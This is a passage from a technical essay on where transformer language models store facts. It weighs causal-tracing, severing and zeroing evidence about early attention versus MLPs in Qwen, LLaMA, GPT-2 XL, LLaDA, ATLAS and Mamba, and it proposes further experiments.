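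The DeepSeek models mostly resembled the models they were built from. The model based on LLaMA-3.1-8B depended mainly on early MLPs, and the 14-billion-parameter model based on Qwen depended on both early attention and early MLPs. But the 7-billion-parameter model, also based on Qwen, gave inconsistent results when Choe and colleagues zeroed its modules, and they left it for further study.

In their appendix, they describe the restoration results for the Qwen models more cautiously than in the main text. They report that MLPs and attention both contribute in the early layers, and suggest that the models use the two jointly. This is better evidence that early attention plays a role than that it matters more than the MLPs.

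The comparison counts against one of the original explanations for early attention effects. If these effects were strong because a shallow model has to gather the name quickly, they should be strongest in models with few layers. But restoration showed no clear attention effect at the last subject token in GPT-2 Small (12 layers), GPT-2 Medium (24 layers) or LLaMA-3.2-3B (28 layers). Qwen-2.5-14B has 48 layers, as many as GPT-2 XL, yet Choe and colleagues list it among the models that rely on early attention.

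This result rules out depth as the sole cause, but gathering the name is still a possible explanation. Even a deep model might have learned to gather it in a few early layers.

Choe and colleagues looked for other architectural causes and found none that fitted every model:

- LLaMA-3.1-8B has wider MLPs than Qwen-2.5-1.5B or Qwen-2.5-14B, but its recall is centred on MLPs. GPT-2 XL has narrower MLPs than either Qwen model, and its recall is centred on MLPs too.
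- Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 336 attention heads in total and Qwen-2.5-14B has 1,920, and both rely on early attention. GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.1-8B fall between them, with 1,200 and 1,024.
- The LLaMA and Qwen models share the same variant of attention, in which several heads use common keys and values.

They suspect a combination of design and training. With so few independent families, the comparison can't separate the effect of Qwen's architecture from that of its training data or procedure.

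### How attention weights could store facts

Attention can store facts in principle, whatever these experiments show about Qwen. The key-value construction for an MLP's second matrix also works for the matrix that determines what an attention head copies out. But exact retrieval needs keys at right angles to each other, and a space of $d$ dimensions can contain at most $d$ such keys, which would limit a matrix in GPT-2 XL to 1,600 facts.

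*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, by Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), shows that a matrix can store many more if the right answer only has to rank first. Give each input $x$ a random vector $e_x$ of length one, and each possible output $y$ a random vector $u_y$ of length one. If $f(x)$ is the right output for $x$, store all $N$ associations in

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top$$

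The score of output $y$ for input $x$ is $u_y^\top W e_x$. The right output gets a score of 1 from its own association. Each other association adds an error equal to the product of two overlaps between random vectors. Each overlap is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, so each error is about $1/d$. Because the errors have random signs, they largely cancel, and their sum is typically around $\sqrt{N}/d$. The right output should therefore score highest as long as $N$ is well below $d^2$.

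Nichani, Lee and Bietti prove that the capacity grows with $d^2$, apart from logarithmic factors, if no two inputs share an output. For GPT-2 XL, $d^2$ is about 2.6 million. A single head's matrix holds less because it passes everything through only 64 dimensions, so its capacity grows with $64 \times 1{,}600$, or about 100,000. These figures describe how capacity scales, and a trained model may store far fewer facts.

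They then considered a synthetic recall task. Each prompt contains one subject token and one relation token among irrelevant tokens, and the model has to give the answer at the end. In their attention-only solution, one head attends to the subject and outputs all of that subject's answers, while another attends to the relation and outputs all the answers that relation can have. The right answer scores highest because both heads promote it, similar to the additive mechanism that Chughtai and colleagues found in real models.

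The solution assumes that different relations never share an answer. Otherwise, the subject's answer to one relation could also be a possible answer to another and tie with the correct answer. The solution also needs enough attention parameters for the number of facts and enough dimensions in each token's vector.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti also trained small transformers on this task. With 32 subjects and 32 relations, they could shrink the MLP and enlarge attention while keeping accuracy near 100%. Even when the MLP was large, attention needed enough parameters to pick out the relevant tokens.

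However, the heads that store facts in this proof are at the end of the prompt, and they read from a subject that is a single token. The proof therefore gives more direct support to the idea that late heads supply the answer than to the idea that early attention at "le" stores the fact. Storage in early heads at the end of a name has a further problem, because the tokens those heads read may not yet represent the whole name.

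Suppose North Tower and South Bridge are in Seattle, while North Bridge and South Tower are in Chicago. Each of the four words appears in one Seattle name and one Chicago name. A head that adds a fixed contribution from each word can't separate the Seattle names from the Chicago names, but an MLP that processes the combined vector can. A head could also separate them if its attention weights changed from name to name, and in later layers each word's vector may already contain information about the other word. The very first attention layers still seem poorly suited to storing facts about whole names, although they could store associations with single words such as "Chicago".

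The paper leaves open to what extent large models use such memories, and whether an experimenter could tell if a particular fact is stored in attention or in an MLP.

### Early attention in other recent models

Other traces of Qwen models also show an effect from early attention, but they differ on its importance. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) traced Qwen2.5-7B and found strong attention effects in roughly layers 1 to 5, at both the middle and last subject tokens. The strongest MLP effects were in the middle layers, especially at the last subject token. The paper treats both module types as storing facts and proposes editing attention as well as MLPs.

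*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* traces the instruction-tuned version of the same model and also reports an early attention effect, but describes it as secondary to that of the MLPs. The same secondary effect appears in Dream, which started from Qwen's weights and was then trained to fill in masked tokens. The pattern therefore seems to have persisted after the training objective changed, which suggests that it comes from something Qwen had already learned or from the architecture the two models share.

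LLaMA models show less sign that early attention at the subject carries the fact. The same paper reports no secondary attention effect in LLaMA-3-8B. *PRISM Edit* traced that model on 500 facts whose answers change over time, and found that MLPs in layers 4 to 8 dominated at the last subject token. Restoring MLP outputs there raised the answer's probability by up to 54.9 percentage points, at layer 4. Attention mattered mainly at the last prompt token.

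*Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated both the causal traces and the severing experiment on Gemma-2-2B. The effects of severing the MLPs and severing attention differed most in layers 3 to 10, so the contrast that Meng and colleagues found isn't confined to GPT models.

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) found evidence of a broader role for attention. They used gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each module's corrupted output with its clean one. In every text model they tested, including several from the Llama family, both attention and MLPs in the early layers scored highly at the tokens of the name.

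Venhoff and colleagues' score estimates how much the whole next-token prediction would change, regardless of whether the change helps or hurts. A high score for attention shows that it handles information about the subject, but that information could be the subject's identity rather than the fact. They also tested the early MLPs more directly, using questions that models that answer questions about images got wrong but the text models they were built from got right. Copying in the text model's early MLP outputs for the subject's name recovered 35% of the answers on average, against 16% when the outputs were copied to random positions. This is good evidence that early MLP outputs carry something needed for recall, but the test didn't copy attention outputs, so it doesn't compare the two.

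Together, these traces suggest that early attention effects are common in Qwen models and weaker or absent in most LLaMA models. The traces don't show whether attention adds a fact or prepares the input for an MLP that adds it.

### Whether lost gathering explains the results

The damage from zeroing early attention is consistent with the MLPs storing every fact about the Space Needle. If "le" can't attend to "Space" and "Need" in the layers where the model normally assembles the name, the MLPs receive a poor representation of it and retrieve the wrong information. The 50 top-ranked tokens would then fit the Space Needle less well.

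Nichani, Lee and Bietti's proof includes a second solution to their recall task, in which attention stores none of the facts and only passes the subject and relation to an MLP that stores all the facts. Zeroing attention in that model would still leave it unable to use the subject or the relation.

Restoring attention outputs is ambiguous in a similar way. The clean outputs can bring an intact name into a hidden state damaged by noise, and the MLPs in later layers can then look up the fact. The attention effects at the middle subject tokens of Qwen2.5-7B fit this explanation quite well, because the whole name isn't available at those tokens and the model may be passing on parts of it.

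Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, give a real example of attention that seems to prepare the input for a lookup in the MLPs. They traced LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked tokens and can attend in both directions. They hid the subject behind mask tokens instead of adding noise, then restored different early modules:

| Restored modules | Share of the lost probability recovered |
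|---|---|
| First layer's attention | 23.8% |
| First layer's MLP | −1.5% |
| MLPs of the next eight layers | 78.1% |
| First layer's attention and MLPs of the next eight layers | 94.3% |

Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the first layer's attention helps form the state that the next MLPs use to look up the fact. When they let the subject tokens attend only to the words expressing the relation, attention kept 84% of its effect. When they let these tokens attend only to one another, it kept 21%. So early attention in LLaDA mainly brings in the relation, which attention at "le" can't do in a GPT model because causal masking hides the relation from it. The study supports the general idea that attention prepares an MLP lookup, but it is weak evidence that gathering the name explains the Qwen results.

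The restoration figures also don't prove that the attention effect passes through the MLPs. An experimenter could test this by restoring the first layer's attention while freezing the next eight MLPs. If attention only prepares the MLPs' input, most of the 23.8% should disappear.

A result from Choe and colleagues counts against the view that early attention only gathers the parts of the subject's name. They repeated the restoration test on 100 prompts with single-token subjects, which have no other parts to gather. The early attention effects in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and its DeepSeek version were still stronger than in the GPT models. They conclude that the reliance on early attention is intrinsic to Qwen.

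Choe and colleagues' restoration result for single-token subjects shows that the effect doesn't depend on names with several tokens. But a token can also attend to itself, so the clean attention output may contain a clean copy of the subject. Restoring that output could repair the damaged name without adding any facts. A knockout on the intact prompt would avoid this problem, because without noise the subject's own embedding would still be there. Choe and colleagues reported only restoration for these subjects. If zeroing early attention lowered the score for single-token subjects as much as it does for longer names, failure to gather the name's tokens could not be the main reason for the drop.

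The MLP-severed runs provide some evidence that doesn't depend on how well severing works for attention. A hidden state restored just after the fourth layer of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, where the attention effect is concentrated, already contains the clean attention output. If that output included the fact in a form that later tokens could use, freezing the MLPs above that layer should leave much of the recovery intact.

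The 83.55% drop from severing MLPs in this model makes that seem unlikely, though the figure is for the selected MLP layers, not this particular restored state. The value of the MLP-severed curve just above the fourth layer would be better evidence. Even a very low value there would not rule out facts stored in attention, since the early heads might add them in a form that the MLPs have to convert before later tokens can use them.

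## Is severing attention as strong a test as severing MLPs?

When Meng and colleagues severed attention at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL, they saw no gap like the one for MLPs, and in GPT-J the attention-severed curve didn't shift at all. These results count against attention only if freezing it there removes about as much of its normal work as freezing the MLPs removes of theirs. There is good reason to doubt this, because the experimenter restores only one token and attention depends on several.

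### What attention can read after a restoration

Once the experimenter restores the state at "le", the next MLP there has an almost clean input and can respond much as it would in the clean run. Attention at "le" also reads "The", "Space" and "Need", which stay corrupted in every layer, so the restoration gives it only part of its normal input.

We can see what severing removes by writing out a single attention head at token $i$, leaving out normalisation. The head's output after the restoration differs from its output in the corrupted run by

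$$\tilde a_i - a_{i*} = \sum_{j<i} (\tilde\alpha_{ij} - \alpha_{ij*})\,W_{VO}\,h_{j*} + W_{VO}\left(\tilde\alpha_{ii}\,\tilde h_i - \alpha_{ii*}\,h_{i*}\right)$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is token $i$'s attention weight on token $j$, and the hidden states come from the layer below. A star marks the corrupted run and a tilde marks the run with the restoration. Severing attention deletes this difference. The sum covers changes in how strongly "le" attends to the earlier tokens, whose contents are corrupted identically in both runs. The last term is what "le" receives from itself. Neither the sum nor the last term contains clean information from "Space" or "Need".

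Suppose the model can't recall the fact without gathering the name. If attention gathers it below the restored layer, the restored state already contains the whole name, whether or not the experimenter freezes attention afterwards. If attention would normally gather it above that layer, it fails to do so in both runs, because "Space" and "Need" are still corrupted. The attention gap is the difference between the two runs, so it can be near zero even though gathering was essential.

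This argument rests on how the runs are defined and still needs an experimental test. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* also concludes that severing understates attention's role, but attributes this to information rerouting around the severed modules.

### An invented name with two tokens

An invented model splits the name "Space Needle" into "Space" and "Needle". One attention head at "Needle" copies in "Space", always with the same weight. An MLP then looks up the joined name and adds "Seattle", which attention at the end of the prompt reads. Adding noise to both tokens lowers the right answer's score by nine points.

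| Where we restore "Needle" | Nothing frozen | Attention frozen | MLP frozen | Attention gap | MLP gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the join | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the join, before the MLP | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| After the MLP | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The attention gap is zero in every row. But if we zeroed the joining head in the clean run, the MLP would receive only half the name and the model would lose all nine points.

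Gathering does affect the curves here, since the unsevered effect jumps from 0 to 9 once the restored state includes the join. In a real model, this rise would be hard to interpret because each layer's MLP also adds to the state.

If we instead restore both tokens before the join, attention has a clean "Space" to copy, and the unsevered run recovers nine points. Freezing attention puts the corrupted "Space" back and recovers nothing. The attention gap in the same model is now nine points because we restored one more token.

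### What severing attention can still detect

Severing attention is still a useful test because of the term for what "le" reads from itself. When "le" attends to itself, the head's matrix acts on the restored state much as a small linear layer would. Suppose a head in layer 12 read the complete name from "le" and wrote "Seattle" back to the same token. Freezing that head would remove its contribution, and an attention gap would appear unless something else could supply the city. The flat curve for GPT-J is therefore decent evidence that attention doesn't look up facts this way, at least as a main route.

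The result of severing attention is much weaker evidence about a head that reads "Space" and writes a fact associated with that word. This is because the head's contribution is already part of the restored state if the head is below the restored layer, and the head reads a corrupted token if it is above that layer.

Some prompts also have words before the subject, such as "The headquarters of". The noise leaves those words intact, so attention at the name can read them normally. If reading them matters, severing attention can detect it. The Space Needle prompt has no such words.

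The amount of gathering the experiment can miss above the restored layer is also limited. In GPT-2 XL, restoring "le" in the lowest layers recovered some of the answer while the rest of the name stayed corrupted, so that part of the recovery can't have depended on reading clean earlier tokens in higher layers. The same applies to GPT-NeoX, where Meng and colleagues report large positive effects from restoring early states at the last subject token.

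At the best layer in GPT-2 XL, restoring "le" recovered an average of 8.7 of the 18.6 points lost to the noise. Gathering clean information above that layer could have added at most the other 9.9 points. Some of that remaining loss probably has another cause, since later tokens can also attend directly to "Space" and "Need", and they attend to the corrupted subject in the layers below the restoration.

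### When attention has clean tokens to read

If the argument is right, attention gaps should be more common when the tokens that attention reads are clean. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran the severing experiment under this condition in *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective*. They used GPT-2 XL and 1,207 facts from Meng and colleagues' data, but added the noise to the tokens expressing the relation instead of the subject.

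Wei and colleagues restored hidden states at the last corrupted token, which is a relation token. Severing the MLPs opened a gap between the severed and unsevered results in the early and middle layers, and severing attention opened one in roughly layers 10 to 20. They concluded that attention layers, as well as MLPs, store knowledge about relations.

In the Space Needle prompt, the relation tokens "is", "in" and "downtown" come after the subject. Causal masking keeps their noise away from the subject, so "le" has its clean value in every layer. Once the experimenter restores "downtown", attention at that token can use the relation to fetch clean information about the tower. Freezing attention interferes with this retrieval. We'd expect an attention gap if attention extracts the answer from the subject, even if attention stores no knowledge about relations.

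A gap at layers 10 to 20 also doesn't mean that the relevant attention is in those layers, because the frozen modules are above the restored layer. It could be higher up, where Geva and colleagues found most of their extraction heads in GPT-2 XL.

Wei and colleagues define the effect as a change in the probability of the relation, but they also corrupt the relation's tokens, so those tokens must already be in the prompt. They presumably measured the probability of the object instead. If they did measure the relation's probability, their experiment is less comparable with the original.

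More broadly, they wanted to explain a failure of editing. After ROME edited a new relation between two names into GPT-2 XL, the matching object was more probable than the original on only 27.9% of ordinary prompts. They suspected that current methods fail because these methods leave attention unchanged, but they didn't test this by editing attention.

The study shows that severing can detect attention's contribution in GPT-2 XL. But it isn't a controlled comparison with the result at the last subject token, because it changed both which tokens were corrupted and which token was restored. Attention also has a larger effect near the end of the prompt in ordinary causal tracing.

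### Copying an answer from a passage

*Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (Farahani and Johansson, 2024) gives a comparison within one model, ATLAS, which answers questions with the help of a retrieved passage and can either copy the answer from it or recall one from training. When asked for the capital of Sweden and given a passage calling Milan the official capital of Sweden, ATLAS answered "Milan" with a probability of 95%. When the passage said only that Milan had been the capital since 1634, ATLAS answered "Stockholm" with a probability of 51%.

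One experiment replaced the object in the passage with another real one and traced which internal states moved the model towards the false answer. Severing the MLPs substantially reduced the effect of the object tokens, particularly in the middle layers, whereas severing attention changed it only slightly.

A second experiment examined how the model determines whether a passage is relevant. It kept the false object in the passage and added noise to the passage's subject or relation tokens. Both MLPs and attention contributed at these tokens in the early layers.

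The asymmetry argument can explain the difference. In the copying experiment, the two passages differ only in the object, so a restored object token can already contain everything that distinguishes Milan from Stockholm, leaving little for attention at that token to add. To judge relevance, the model has to compare the passage with the question, which stays clean. Attention at "Sweden" in the passage can read "Sweden" in the question, so freezing that attention removes useful information.

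However, the experiments also differ in how they corrupt the input, with one using a real replacement and the other noise. ATLAS's encoder attends in both directions, so a restored token can change its neighbours and then read the result back from them in a higher layer. This can't happen at "le" in a GPT model. Farahani and Johansson also don't make clear whether they froze modules at the restored token alone or at every token. Their results fit the argument but support it only modestly.

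### A possible counterexample in Mamba

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) severed paths in Mamba-2.8b, which has neither attention nor MLPs. Each of its blocks has a path that brings in information from earlier tokens and a gate computed from the token's own state. The block multiplies the two and applies a matrix to the result.

They replaced the subject with another real one, for example Michael Jordan with Pelé. They then restored Jordan's state at the last subject token and froze the mixing path at that token to its values for Pelé. Over 400 facts, freezing the path significantly reduced recovery when the restored layer was below about layer 27, although any earlier tokens of the name still had their values for the wrong subject.

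Severing Mamba's token-mixing path had a clear effect even without clean neighbours, but that path also carries the token's own content, and the gate can affect the block's output only by multiplying what comes along it. Freezing the path therefore blocks part of the response to the restored state itself, so the result isn't a clear counterexample. In a transformer, we'd have to freeze attention and part of the MLP's computation to get a similar result. Freezing the gate reduced the recovery more than freezing the mixing path, and freezing the block's whole output reduced it most.

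In this study, restoration and severing disagreed in the opposite direction from the Qwen results. When Sen Sharma and colleagues restored only the mixing path's outputs, ten layers at a time, they found a strong effect at the end of the prompt but not at the last subject token, even though severing the path there mattered. This could be because restoring one factor in a multiplication doesn't help much while the other is still wrong.

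### Whether information reroutes around severed attention

Choe and colleagues found that restoring early attention had a large effect in their Qwen-based models, while severing it had little. They suggested that information can take other paths when one route through attention is closed. An MLP works on each token independently, so in their view severing it disrupts the flow directly. They cite Elhage and colleagues' account of transformers for this, but they didn't test it.

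Information from "Space" can enter "le" only through attention at "le". Freezing a few attention layers could still let the information through the others, so it could have been rerouted when Choe and colleagues severed only the layers with the most concentrated effects. Freezing every attention layer above the restored state removes those other routes. When Choe and colleagues extended their severing experiments to the full range of layers, severing early attention still reduced the effect less than severing early MLPs.

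Later tokens can also attend to "Space" directly, without going through "le". But "Space" is corrupted in these runs, so this route carries no clean information.

The restored state itself can still reach later layers when attention is frozen, because each layer only adds to the hidden state. The same is true when MLPs are frozen, so this doesn't explain why severing one type of module matters more than severing the other.

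The lack of clean neighbours explains the Qwen results better. Restoring attention outputs puts back the information attention gathered from an intact name, and zeroing them on an intact prompt removes that information, so both have an effect. Severing attention after restoring one token changes little, because attention couldn't gather a clean name in either run.

We'd see the same three results if early attention brought in facts associated with the earlier tokens as well as the tokens' identities. So the argument can reconcile the tests, but it doesn't show whether attention carries facts.

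### Compensation by other layers

A model can also compensate for the removal of a component. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that removing the output of one attention layer often led another attention layer to make up for part of the loss.

When only a few attention layers are severed, another attention layer could compensate and hide the effect. This is less likely when every attention layer at "le" above the restored state is frozen, because only the MLPs at "le" and the modules at later tokens can then compensate. Compensation could also hide some of the effect of severing MLPs, so it gives no reason to dismiss the large MLP gap.

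The missing clean tokens explain the Qwen results more simply than compensation alone. Later layers can respond to zeroed attention too, yet zeroing early attention lowered the score. They would therefore have to compensate well for severing but poorly for zeroing. This is possible, since the tests use different prompts and measures.

Layers that share a task cause a related problem. In LLaDA, which fills in masked tokens, Guo and colleagues found that no single MLP layer recovered more than about 3% of the lost probability, although eight early MLPs together recovered most of it. When they restored ten layers at a time, they also found an apparent second peak at layers 18 to 25, but concluded that it came from adding up many small, redundant contributions.

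A test that changes one layer at a time can miss MLPs that matter a great deal as a group, but could more easily find an attention effect concentrated in one layer. To compare module types fairly, the experimenter should freeze the same layers for both, then repeat the test with different numbers of layers. Choe and colleagues instead selected the layers where effects were most concentrated, separately for attention and MLPs.

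### Corrupted values and zeros

Freezing an MLP at its corrupted value removes its response to the clean state and keeps its response to a damaged name, which may push the model towards a wrong answer. In the earlier invented example, restoring the clean state gave the right answer a probability of 17%, and severing the MLPs reduced this to 10%. Suppose setting the same MLP outputs to zero gives 13%. We could then attribute four points of the seven-point gap to the missing response and three to the wrong signal.

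Attention's corrupted outputs are often closer than the MLPs' to what it would produce after the restoration, because attention still reads the same corrupted earlier tokens. Freezing attention may therefore inject less conflicting signal than freezing the MLPs. This is a second way the two tests may differ in strength, although the size of this effect has to be measured.

Zeroing a module's output avoids injecting a signal about the wrong subject, but zero isn't neutral. The module may add a component that is similar on every prompt and that later layers depend on. Zeroing removes this component along with any information about the subject, so the answer could disappear even if the module contributed nothing specific to the Space Needle. Freezing the output at its corrupted value would preserve the shared component.

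Choe and colleagues regard zeroing as the more reliable way to assess attention. It avoids corrupted neighbours because they apply it to an intact prompt. But they zero attention in five consecutive layers, which may leave "le" in a state that never occurs in ordinary text. They could check this by replacing each attention output with its average over many prompts. If the score recovered, losing the component shared across prompts would explain the drop. If it stayed low, attention's response to the particular prompt would matter.

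Sen Sharma and colleagues used values from another real subject instead of noise or zeros, because noise can create states outside the model's normal range. They also ran their experiments on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size, and concluded that transformers divide early recall between module types more cleanly than Mamba does. This suggests that the contrast between MLPs and attention isn't just an effect of noise.

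Another subject's values can still inject a wrong signal, one more coherent than noise. For example, frozen outputs for Pelé may promote "soccer" while the restored state promotes "basketball". A low severed effect could then come from competition between the two answers as well as from the loss of the right one.

### Restoring the whole subject

The most direct test of the asymmetry would restore all the subject tokens after a given layer, then sever attention at "le" alone. If attention were left intact, every hidden state above that layer in the name would return to its clean value. Attention at "le" would then draw on clean tokens, so severing it would remove whatever they normally supply.

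If the attention gap stayed small even when the experimenter restored the lowest layers, the model wouldn't need attention to gather much information at "le". If the gap was large at the lowest layers but disappeared by layer 6, the model would need attention in the low layers, but little above layer 6.

We can't predict the result by adding up the effects of restoring each token separately. In GPT-NeoX, Meng and colleagues found that restoring states at tokens before the last subject token made the right answer less likely. Partly restoring a name may sometimes hurt the prediction more than leaving it fully corrupted.

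Gathering and storage in attention both predict a gap in this test. A companion run could help to separate them by restoring the whole subject and freezing the MLPs at all the subject tokens. If MLPs at the subject supply the facts that attention doesn't, and later tokens can't replace them, the predictions for restoring low layers would be:

| Role of attention at "le" | Attention frozen at "le" | MLPs frozen at every subject token |
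|---|---|---|
| Gathers the name only | Large loss | Almost no recovery |
| Gathers the name and adds facts | Large loss | Some recovery |
| Neither is needed | Little loss | Almost no recovery |

The companion run would still miss facts that attention supplies in a form the MLPs have to convert. Some recovery would therefore be stronger evidence that attention stores facts than no recovery would be that it doesn't.

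No one seems to have published a version of this test, though it may appear in an appendix or a code repository. The severing experiments on GPT-2 XL, ATLAS and Mamba restored one token's state at a time.

Guo and colleagues divided up the links that the first attention layer uses at LLaDA's subject tokens. Links from each subject token to itself preserved only 3% of the layer's effect, so nearly all of it depended on other tokens. The same division at "le" in a GPT model would show whether attention mainly brings in information from earlier tokens or processes what is already at "le". LLaDA's result can't settle this because its subject tokens can also attend to the relation.

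### Changing the name and the frozen values

Subjects with one-token names offer another test. If early attention matters only for combining a name's tokens, severing or zeroing it should have little effect on these subjects. If it also adds facts by reading the token itself, severing it should reduce the recovery from restoring the earliest states, unless another module compensates.

Severing and zeroing attention on the one-token prompts that Choe and colleagues used for restoration would be a cheap next step.

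One-token names tend to be common, so the model may have learned more about them, which could skew a comparison with longer names. Using pairs of short and long names for the same thing would hold the fact constant. The experimenter should also put a few neutral words before the subject, since a token at the start of a prompt can attend only to itself.

To test how much the frozen values matter, one could restore the Space Needle's state and freeze the MLPs at their outputs for a Chicago landmark. A second run could freeze them at their average outputs for many landmarks in different cities. The average would keep what the outputs have in common, but most city-specific signals would cancel out. If the Chicago outputs reduced the probability of "Seattle" much more than the average did, much of the gap would come from the signal for the wrong city.

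Outputs from a prompt about another Seattle landmark would be a useful comparison. If they preserved "Seattle" better than the average did, they must contain something that helps the model predict the city. That could be the city itself or the other landmark's identity, from which later modules could recall the city. The experimenter could repeat these runs for attention after restoring the whole subject, so that the severed modules would have clean information to use in both tests.
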